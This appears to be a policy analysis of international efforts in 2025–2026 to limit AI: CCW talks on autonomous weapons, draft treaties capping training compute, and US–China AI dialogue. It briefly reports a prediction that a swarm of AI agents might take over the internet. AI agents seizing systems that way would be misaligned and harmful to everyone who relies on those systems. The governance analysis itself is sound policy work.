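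The American objection to global governance could also apply to this text, but it is less likely to explain the British and French votes, since both governments supported the resolution on military AI. In 2022 they had also joined the United States in promising to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to non-nuclear states setting terms for their command systems, or to the reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, but the vote alone does not show which.

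### The experts' text of September 2026

By August 2026 more than seventy states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, records his account of the agreed elements:

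- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon
- confirmation that the laws of war apply to such weapons
- a requirement of human judgement and control, with some explanation of how people exercise it
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, so that users can understand its likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

Delegations had given up a good deal of the text to reach consensus. The Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted that the text lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and did not mention ethics. The French delegate listed other omissions, including legal reviews of weapons that change after approval and limits on a system's freedom to alter its own mission.

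Almost everyone praised the report, but they disagreed about what to do next. Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama wanted negotiations to follow. Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions, wanted each state to choose its own methods of control, and asked that the group remain a forum for discussion. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. China asked only for a mandate acceptable to all.

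The American delegate said the experts had run out of time to discuss how existing law applied and when states should review modified weapons, and asked for several more years, more sessions each year and specialised subgroups. The French list shows that these two topics were real gaps, but a longer timetable would also suit a country that was developing such weapons and didn't want binding rules.

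### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. The ICRC and campaign groups wanted binding rules within a year. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

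Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The German news agency DPA, cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, reported that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end and that no other state supported the demand.

Russia had explained its position a year earlier at a meeting on another CCW protocol. The Russian Federation's *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации* (2025), a statement by its head of delegation, argues that the rules of procedure are vague about observers and give them no automatic right to speak in formal sessions. Russia would accept observers attending and submitting papers. Each observer could also speak once, informally, after governments had finished discussing all substantive items, provided that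 it did not "politicise" the debate.

Russia had already raised this objection in 2023, when the parties held their whole annual meeting informally, and again in 2024, as *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes, so it didn't invent the objection to stop the talks on autonomous weapons. In 2025 the parties cut the annual meeting to 31 minutes. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its conduct in Ukraine, and its complaint about politicised statements makes that plausible. The objection used up time at a five-day conference, kept critics out of many of the discussions, and prevented the parties from formally reviewing how they were carrying out the existing protocols.

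The conference ended early on 21 November, after negotiations through the night. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes this as a softened agreement with no commitment to binding rules.

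The experts have 2027 and 2028 to do the work, and in 2028 they will recommend the instrument's legal form, Anews reported. A binding protocol is one possibility. The mandate still goes further than the last one, which called only for elements of an instrument. But the parties must again decide by consensus, so a state that refuses binding rules now can refuse them again in 2028.

Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty during the conference and called the result "watered-down". The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Both descriptions are fair, because Russia and the United States had kept out any promise of a treaty but had agreed to work on an international text whose content neither could fully control.

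The majority's strongest bargaining tool may be the threat to move negotiations to another forum. Russia had called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and India had warned against parallel rules, so the states least willing to accept a treaty also wanted to keep the subject in Geneva. But the threat was less convincing because South Africa, which wanted negotiations, also warned against moving them elsewhere. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. That would keep opponents from blocking the conference, though adopting the protocol would probably still require consensus.

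The General Assembly could start negotiations even if some states objected, and the October vote suggests that supporters have enough votes. But they would lose more by leaving the current forum than they did in 1997. Many of the governments that went to Ottawa had mines to destroy, and their armies could do without them. Leading developers of autonomous weapons, including the United States, Russia and Israel, voted against negotiating at all, and China abstained. A treaty without them would at first bind mostly states with fewer such weapons. Its effect on the others would depend on outside pressure of the kind that restrained some non-members over landmines but failed in wartime.

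## What proposed limits on AI training compute would bind, and whom

A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict what armies do with AI. Some researchers want governments to act earlier and limit how capable a general-purpose AI system anyone may build. Governments would do this by limiting the computing power, or compute, used for training, the process in which chips adjust billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well.

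In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present a full draft treaty with fifteen articles. They want to postpone AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades, because they fear it could cause human extinction. Researchers, not a state, wrote the draft, but its terms would still favour some states over others.

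### Why compute, and how a threshold works

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate it in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed in practice and the length of the run. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, a hundred times as much.

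Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests of finished models can miss dangers nobody has thought of. Compute is only a stand-in for danger, but larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and an inspector can measure a run and stop it before it finishes.

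Chips are also easier to control than software. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Only three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could therefore track new chips from the factory onwards.

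A compute threshold can trigger a mild duty or an outright ban. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares two rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither rule bans training above its threshold or counts the compute used for inference, which means running a model after training.

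### The draft agreement of 2025

The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It counts low-precision operations in full, so a developer could not stay under the cap by lowering precision. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. For these runs, the developer must also disclose its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

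By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the cap. The draft lets people keep using them, partly because developers have published many of them and nobody could recall the copies. It limits further training of any existing model to 10²³ FLOP.

Any cluster of chips with more capacity than sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft would also restrict research on more efficient training, better AI chips and better ways to make them.

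A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and update the definitions. It would answer to an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could also amend the agreement without a vote of the other parties.

These rules would make the two leading powers hard to police. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can block an investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention. Each would still gather its own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learned. But if one suspected a secret site in the other's territory and could not get an inspection, it would have to rely on pressure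 such as sanctions. The draft allows sabotage or military attack as a last resort, which the Council would review afterwards.

The ban on large training runs has no transition period. Article V gives states 120 days to find, list and consolidate every covered cluster, but an appendix sets a different timetable:

- first day: clusters of more than 10,000 H100s
- day 10: more than 1,000
- day 100: more than 100
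- second year: the rest

Prohibition therefore comes before complete inspection, which is closer to the order Gromyko proposed in 1946 than to Baruch's. Scher and colleagues also sketch earlier steps that could build trust. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and some tracking of chips. They would then tell each other in confidence where their data centres are and give notice of major training runs, and later test verification methods while negotiating the treaty. Most of these steps require little sacrifice. But neither country could make a data centre's location secret again after disclosing it, and the draft treaty provides for attacks on data centres.

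### The pause button and the five-year limit

Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include a campaigner from the group PauseAI, propose a "Compute Pause Button" built largely into the hardware. Each chip would count its own operations and stop at a cap, or would work only while it had a valid licence. Licensing through updates to existing chips could be ready within a year, but a well-resourced owner might get around it. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years of research. A developer could also evade the cap by splitting a large run into smaller ones.

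*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how a compute limit should end. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. A great power would comply mainly for fear of losing its reputation.

| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Finke |
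|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ as an example | No figure |
| Who is in charge | The United States and China | An international or multilateral body, with membership left open | The signatories |
| Who changes the cap | The Council by consensus; the technical body's head alone for up to 30 days | Regulators, advised by an expert panel | The signatories, on conditions that a new organisation proposes |
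| Duration | Unlimited | Temporary, with no date | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Notice to leave | Twelve months, and the state loses its chips | No treaty text | Four months |

### Where to set the cap

The United States leads in frontier AI, China follows closely, and most other countries have no frontier industry, so the level of a cap would affect them differently. Koopmanschap and Barten list a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP for the "pause button" proposal and 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher, for the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre.

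Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-R1 about 4×10²⁴. They put gpt-oss-120B, an open model from the American company OpenAI, at 5×10²⁴. Outside estimates for two closed American models are about 2×10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 5×10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025).

The cluster size a cheat would need also depends on the cap. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates that, at recent rates of progress, a training run longer than about four and a half months makes little sense, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. The third column uses that maximum run length and the chip speeds in the draft agreement.

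| Cap | Which of the five models exceed it | H100s needed to reach it in four and a half months | Whose training it stops, judging by these models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | All five | About 85 | The leader's and the follower's |
| 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | About 8,500 | The leader's largest runs |
| 10²⁷ | None | About 85,000 | Nobody's at first |

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop both the United States and China from training models on the scale of those they already have. The United States would stay ahead for a time by using its existing models, but it could no longer use its larger stock of chips to train bigger ones. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American technological lead. A country without a frontier industry could reach the cap in twelve days with 1,000 H100s, costing roughly $30 million at 2025 prices, but it could not train models on the scale of those the United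 States and China kept.

The close follower would gain most from a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on training compute. DeepSeek could use 25 times as much compute as it did for R1 before reaching the cap, while xAI could not repeat a training run as large as Grok 4's. American companies would have to rely on existing models, better methods and more chips for running models.

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would let the leading developer train a model with twice the compute of Grok 4. The paper on distributed training reports that spending on frontier training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year and the computing power a dollar buys by a factor of 1.37, so training compute has grown almost fivefold a year. At that rate, the leader would have reached 10²⁷ about five months after Grok 4, so the largest models of 2026 may already exceed the cap. A treaty would need figures from the companies, because public data allow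 confident estimates for only some models.

High caps are also easier to verify. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more but may miss smaller ones. Breaking a cap of 10²⁷ would take a cluster well above that size, whereas a few server racks could hold about enough chips to break a cap of 10²⁴. A leader that argued for 10²⁷ on these grounds would have a good technical case, but it would also be protecting its lead.

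### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, matching GPT-4 would have taken only about 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2025, which the strictest of the three caps would have allowed. Matching Grok 4 with 10²⁴ FLOP would take between one and a half and nearly six years of further progress.

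Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold by itself. Developers can also improve a model within a cap by fine-tuning it, training it on a stronger model's answers, or letting it run for longer on each question. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast.

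A cap might slow this erosion. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test new methods, and that some methods require training large models. Scher and colleagues don't rely on this slowdown, so their draft also restricts research. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Barnett warns that monitoring researchers would help much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

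Slower progress would also make it more worthwhile to cheat by training for a long time on a few chips. If chips and spending stood still and algorithms improved threefold a year, the longest sensible run would be about eleven months, and some 35 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in that time. This helps explain why the draft would monitor clusters of more than 16, although Scher and colleagues admit that clusters below 100 may be quite hard to find.

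As the cap's effect eroded, the leader would gradually lose the benefit of its existing models, because anyone could train a better one under the same cap. The leader would then have reason to want a lower cap or strict research controls, while a follower would have reason to leave the cap alone.

### The other terms states would fight over

| Term | One choice, and who gains | The opposite choice, and who gains |
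|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | Training only: the leader | Training and inference: the close follower |
| Existing models | Free use: the leader | Shelving the largest: the close follower |
| Chip stocks | A freeze: the leader | Room to catch up: the close follower |
| Military data centres | Lighter inspection: the leader and the close follower | Equal inspection: countries without a frontier industry |
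| Power to change the cap | A veto for the two leading powers: both of them | A wider vote: countries without a frontier industry |
| Benefits | At the owner's discretion: the leader | Guaranteed access: countries without a frontier industry |
| Exit | Short notice, chips kept: the leader | Long notice, chips surrendered: the close follower and the rest |

**Training or inference.** If only training is capped, the state with the most chips can still run more copies of its models and run each one for longer. The draft leaves inference unrestricted because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much. That assumption becomes less safe the longer governments take to sign. But limits on inference would be much harder to enforce. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few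 to run, so inspectors would have to watch very small clusters. Countries without a frontier industry might also object, because inspections would reach their ordinary users.

**Existing models.** A follower could fairly complain that unrestricted use of existing models preserves the leader's head start, as Pakistan complained about India's stocks of fissile material. But it would be hard to verify that the leader had given up its models. The weights of a top open model (the numbers that training produces) take up about one terabyte, and Barnett thinks a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy.

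**Chip stocks.** According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. If China has few chips beyond those, a freeze would leave it with about a twentieth of the total. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and its government might hesitate to declare them. Any state that expected a freeze would have reason to stockpile chips beforehand.

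The draft would relax one American restriction on China, because it would normally allow sales of AI chips between parties. But sales of chipmaking machines would need the Council's consensus, so Washington could still block them. The ban on research into better manufacturing could also preserve the lead of TSMC and its suppliers, if it covered Chinese efforts to match methods already used elsewhere.

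The draft covers military data centres, but at sensitive sites it allows less physical access for foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring. The United States and China would both value this, and as the only Council members they could settle the terms between themselves. Scher and colleagues concede that other states might find the different treatment unfair. This arrangement would also help whichever of the two countries was better at hiding a forbidden training run on a military site.

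**Changing the cap.** The head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. If algorithms improved threefold a year, vetoing a reduction for a year would have much the same effect as tripling the cap. The veto also applies to raising the cap, so either power could prolong the ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the limit when developers reached the same performance with less compute. That could work faster, but the choice of tests and experts would become political.

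Finke's draft gives an advantage to a state that wants the limit to end. The parties would have five years to agree on conditions for relaxing it, such as progress in preventing misuse or loss of control. If they failed, they could agree on two more years or let the agreement expire. A state could therefore end the limit by refusing every proposal, whereas under Scher's draft the same refusal would keep the ban in place.

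**Access to benefits.** Only parties could own large AI clusters, and the draft assumes they may buy chips from one another. This gives a country without a frontier industry a reason to join. Such a country would not have to contribute to the regular budget, which the Council's members pay. But none of the fifteen articles obliges the leading powers to supply chips or models, and nobody could require an owner to share a model. The sketch of earlier stages mentions pooled resources without saying who would contribute or how much.

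Under the draft, a state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and either place its large clusters and chipmaking equipment under Council-approved control or destroy them. The leading state would lose the most, and it is hard to see how anyone could enforce these terms against the United States or China, since each would have a say in what the Council approved. The draft also allows attacks on non-members that try to build forbidden systems, so staying outside would not protect a country.

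Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal is as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and is meant to let signatories stay ahead of an outsider that is building one. But the leader could also use the clause to leave with its chips and finish a four-and-a-half-month training run less than nine months after giving notice. A follower seven months behind would have little time to respond. The five-year end date has a similar weakness. Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the time before expiry to prepare for larger projects, and those with the most chips could prepare best.

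## How governments have answered proposals to limit frontier AI

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China jointly in charge of limiting AI training. The two governments have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023 but have agreed on much less. They have said that humans should control nuclear weapons, and they have promised further talks and a way to warn each other of serious incidents. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. American officials defend the restrictions as a matter of national security, while Chinese officials call them an attempt to hold China back.

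### The Geneva talks of 2024

President Biden and President Xi Jinping approved talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

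China's foreign ministry published its own short account at the time. In both accounts, the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. But the ministry also said that each side had explained how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them, and that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology.

Complaining about the chip rules does not by itself make agreement on AI conditional on changing them. In November 2024, with the rules still in force, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. However, that agreement required no change to either country's AI industry, so it is weak evidence of whether China would accept limits on training while it was short of chips.

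The Americans who dealt with China at the time disagree about why it showed so little interest in runaway AI. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders cared more about using AI across the economy than about building a system that could match people at any intellectual task, so warnings about losing control of such a system seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts this. He notes that the heads of China's top AI laboratories openly complain about a lack of computing power, and that some say they may never catch up with their American competitors. If he is right, the delegation's complaint about export controls was sincere, because the controls were China's biggest problem in AI, even if it was also a convenient way to change the subject.

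Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks and found little interest. This changed in the spring of 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both governments had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they believed the United States was in a race that only one country could win.

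### Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, according to *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. He predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, might be able to take over the internet unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation because China had by far the most advanced AI of any autocratic country. But he also wanted to keep the American advantage, because he thought a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world.

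Amodei therefore asked Washington to keep denying China powerful chips and the machines for making them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted it to act against chip smuggling and Chinese customers' remote use of data centres in other countries.

A simple example shows how the two requests fit together and why China might object to them. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead, with progress measured in months of work at today's pace. The table shows their lead after 14 months.

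| American pace | Chinese pace | American lead after 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 7 |
| Half | Full | 0 |
| Half | Three quarters, because of chip limits | 3.5 |
| Full | Three quarters, because of chip limits | 10.5 |
| Half | Half | 7 |

If American developers slowed to half their pace and China did not slow at all, they would lose their whole lead. Chip limits that held China to three quarters of its pace would preserve half the lead, making a slowdown less risky for the United States. But if the chip limits stayed in place and American developers never slowed down, the lead would grow to ten and a half months. China would be slowed from the start, in return for American restraint that nobody had yet promised.

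An equal slowdown would also affect the two countries differently. If both halved their pace, China would need 14 months instead of seven to reach today's American level. AI progress is less regular than this calculation assumes, and nobody knows how much the chip rules slow Chinese developers.

Trump answered the essay first, on 13 September, by playing down calls for his administration to slow AI. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The same day the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its governance.

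It is less clear what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan reports that it called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The Associated Press instead connects the ministry's comments to a separate dispute, in which American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means copying the abilities of American models by training their own on those models' answers. The ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies used distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. The two reports may well describe the same remarks.

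The Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, said Amodei accepted that a slowdown would need Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that publish their models for anyone to use. Her point about commercial interest is fair, but a real slowdown would restrict Anthropic as well. In the essay, Amodei openly gave keeping China behind as a reason for the chip limits.

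China could not accept Amodei's offer because it came from a company rather than a government. He has no authority over US export rules or other companies, and the US president had dismissed the idea before China's foreign ministry replied. The researcher Liu Shaoshan argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security, which may explain why Chinese institutions took Amodei's essay so seriously.

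The replies are good evidence that Beijing dislikes a slowdown that comes with chip restrictions. They don't show how it would respond to an offer from the American government, or to a slowdown that came with access to chips. Guo's answer did not address the idea of slowing down. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power.

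### The September summit

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. It took place during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led the trade teams, also chaired the AI discussion.

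The Geneva delegations of 2024 came from the diplomatic and security side of government. Putting AI under the trade talks means that the people who discuss its dangers also bargain over tariffs and exports. Either side could easily make progress in one area a condition for progress in the other, though neither government is known to have done so. On the other hand, a trade negotiator can offer concessions that a diplomat specialising in AI safety cannot.

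At the summit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are almost identical except that the American one refers throughout to "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese one to "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's State Council did not use it in its version. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also used "artificial intelligence".

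Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, which the draft treaty would prevent. Trump uses the term for all AI because he dislikes the word "artificial", so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" may have nothing to do with what researchers call superintelligence.

Both versions say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither passage mentions a limit on training. China later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), a warmer description than its officials gave of the 2024 talks. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

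### Chips and human control at Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent described what he wanted from the dialogue in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private body that promotes contact between the two countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He expected officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", and to be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, but that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

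Two days later *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in another state newspaper, China Daily, welcomed cooperation on AI risks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by also restricting technology exports to China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions with new rules that limit Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad.

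Amodei had asked for action on remote access two months earlier. The administration took up this part of his proposal but rejected the slowdown that was supposed to go with it. It may not have been following his advice, since officials had been arguing among themselves about chip sales and a controversy at the chipmaker Nvidia had increased the pressure on them to act. For China, the result was close to the worst outcome in the table above, with tighter chip limits and no American slowdown.

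China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new rules, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met on friendly terms in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026).

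China also promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It did not suspend the AI dialogue in protest at the new chip rules, perhaps because the dialogue required so little of it. A suspension would have been clear evidence of linkage. China also had other reasons to stay on good terms with Trump, including a trade truce due to expire in January.

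Bessent said on television the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in two ways. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

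VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement, so none settles which version is right. Xi's published remark about human control was about AI in general. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what those would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

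The incident channel also remained vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that nobody had publicly said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. The two governments would have to decide what counts as an incident. A narrow definition might exclude an attack by runaway AI agents that caused little damage, and a broad one might require a company to reveal weaknesses to a rival country.

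These details were a natural subject for the next dialogue. United Daily News said it was set for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

In his television interview, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models. The most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the second-tier H200, and he said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips. A government that sees its lead as a safety measure will find it hard to accept a limit that lets its rival catch up.

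### The United Nations and China's new organisation

Most countries take no part in these talks. A United Nations advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mainly in the developing world, belonged to none of seven leading international initiatives on AI governance. Their governments have generally pressed harder for access to computing power, data and training for their own people than for limits on the most advanced models.

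In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one American and one Chinese, that called for help to developing countries. The American resolution, adopted in March, also called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, was about helping countries build their own AI capacity. Each government supported the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. The resolutions cover only non-military AI and do not limit training.

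The Chinese text also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. It doesn't name the American chip rules, but China could cite it against them. Developing countries also had reason to want this language, since rules that keep chips from one country can later be extended to others. The American resolution served its sponsor too, because its standards of safety and trustworthiness resembled those that Washington already favoured at home. Both sponsors could have had these interests and still been sincere in their offers of help.

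In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel of forty experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue is open to every government, including those left out of smaller initiatives, but it cannot set limits and does not cover military AI. The Security Council held a briefing on AI in September 2026, but the United States and China could each veto any binding limit there.

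The Trump administration has opposed even the weaker kind of international oversight. An American official told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also called for care with its "bad elements".

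China, by contrast, has proposed a new body. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published a plan to export complete American AI systems to friendly countries and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Xi Jinping has since called for a framework for governing AI among developing countries, and presents China as a leader in open models.

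An organisation based in Shanghai would give China more say over which AI questions governments discuss, and it could help Chinese companies find customers. Developing countries could still benefit from cheap, open models whatever China's reasons for offering them, just as they could benefit from American exports. Membership would not commit China to slowing its own developers. Like most of the UN's work on AI, the proposal is mainly about spreading the technology.

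### A slower pace and a compute cap

A compute cap needs a number, a rule about what counts towards it and a way to check compliance. Governments or company heads can call for slower or safer AI without deciding any of these, and so without saying what they would give up. Several measures that people call limits on AI would work very differently.

| Measure | Supporters | What it would restrict | Whom it would bind |
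|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export rules | The American government | Access to advanced chips | Chinese buyers, and the companies that supply them |
| Incident channel | The American and Chinese governments | Nothing directly | Neither side's developers |
| White House accord | The American government and six companies | How companies control their models | The six companies, voluntarily |
| Global slowdown | Amodei | The pace of development | Leading developers everywhere |
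| Pause, and a ban on superintelligence | Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress | Advanced AI development | American developers at first |
| Draft treaty of 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | All parties |

Of the government measures in the table, the export rules come closest to limiting training compute. They make it harder for the rival to get large numbers of chips but do not restrict American training runs. The European Union's compute threshold does not forbid large runs either.

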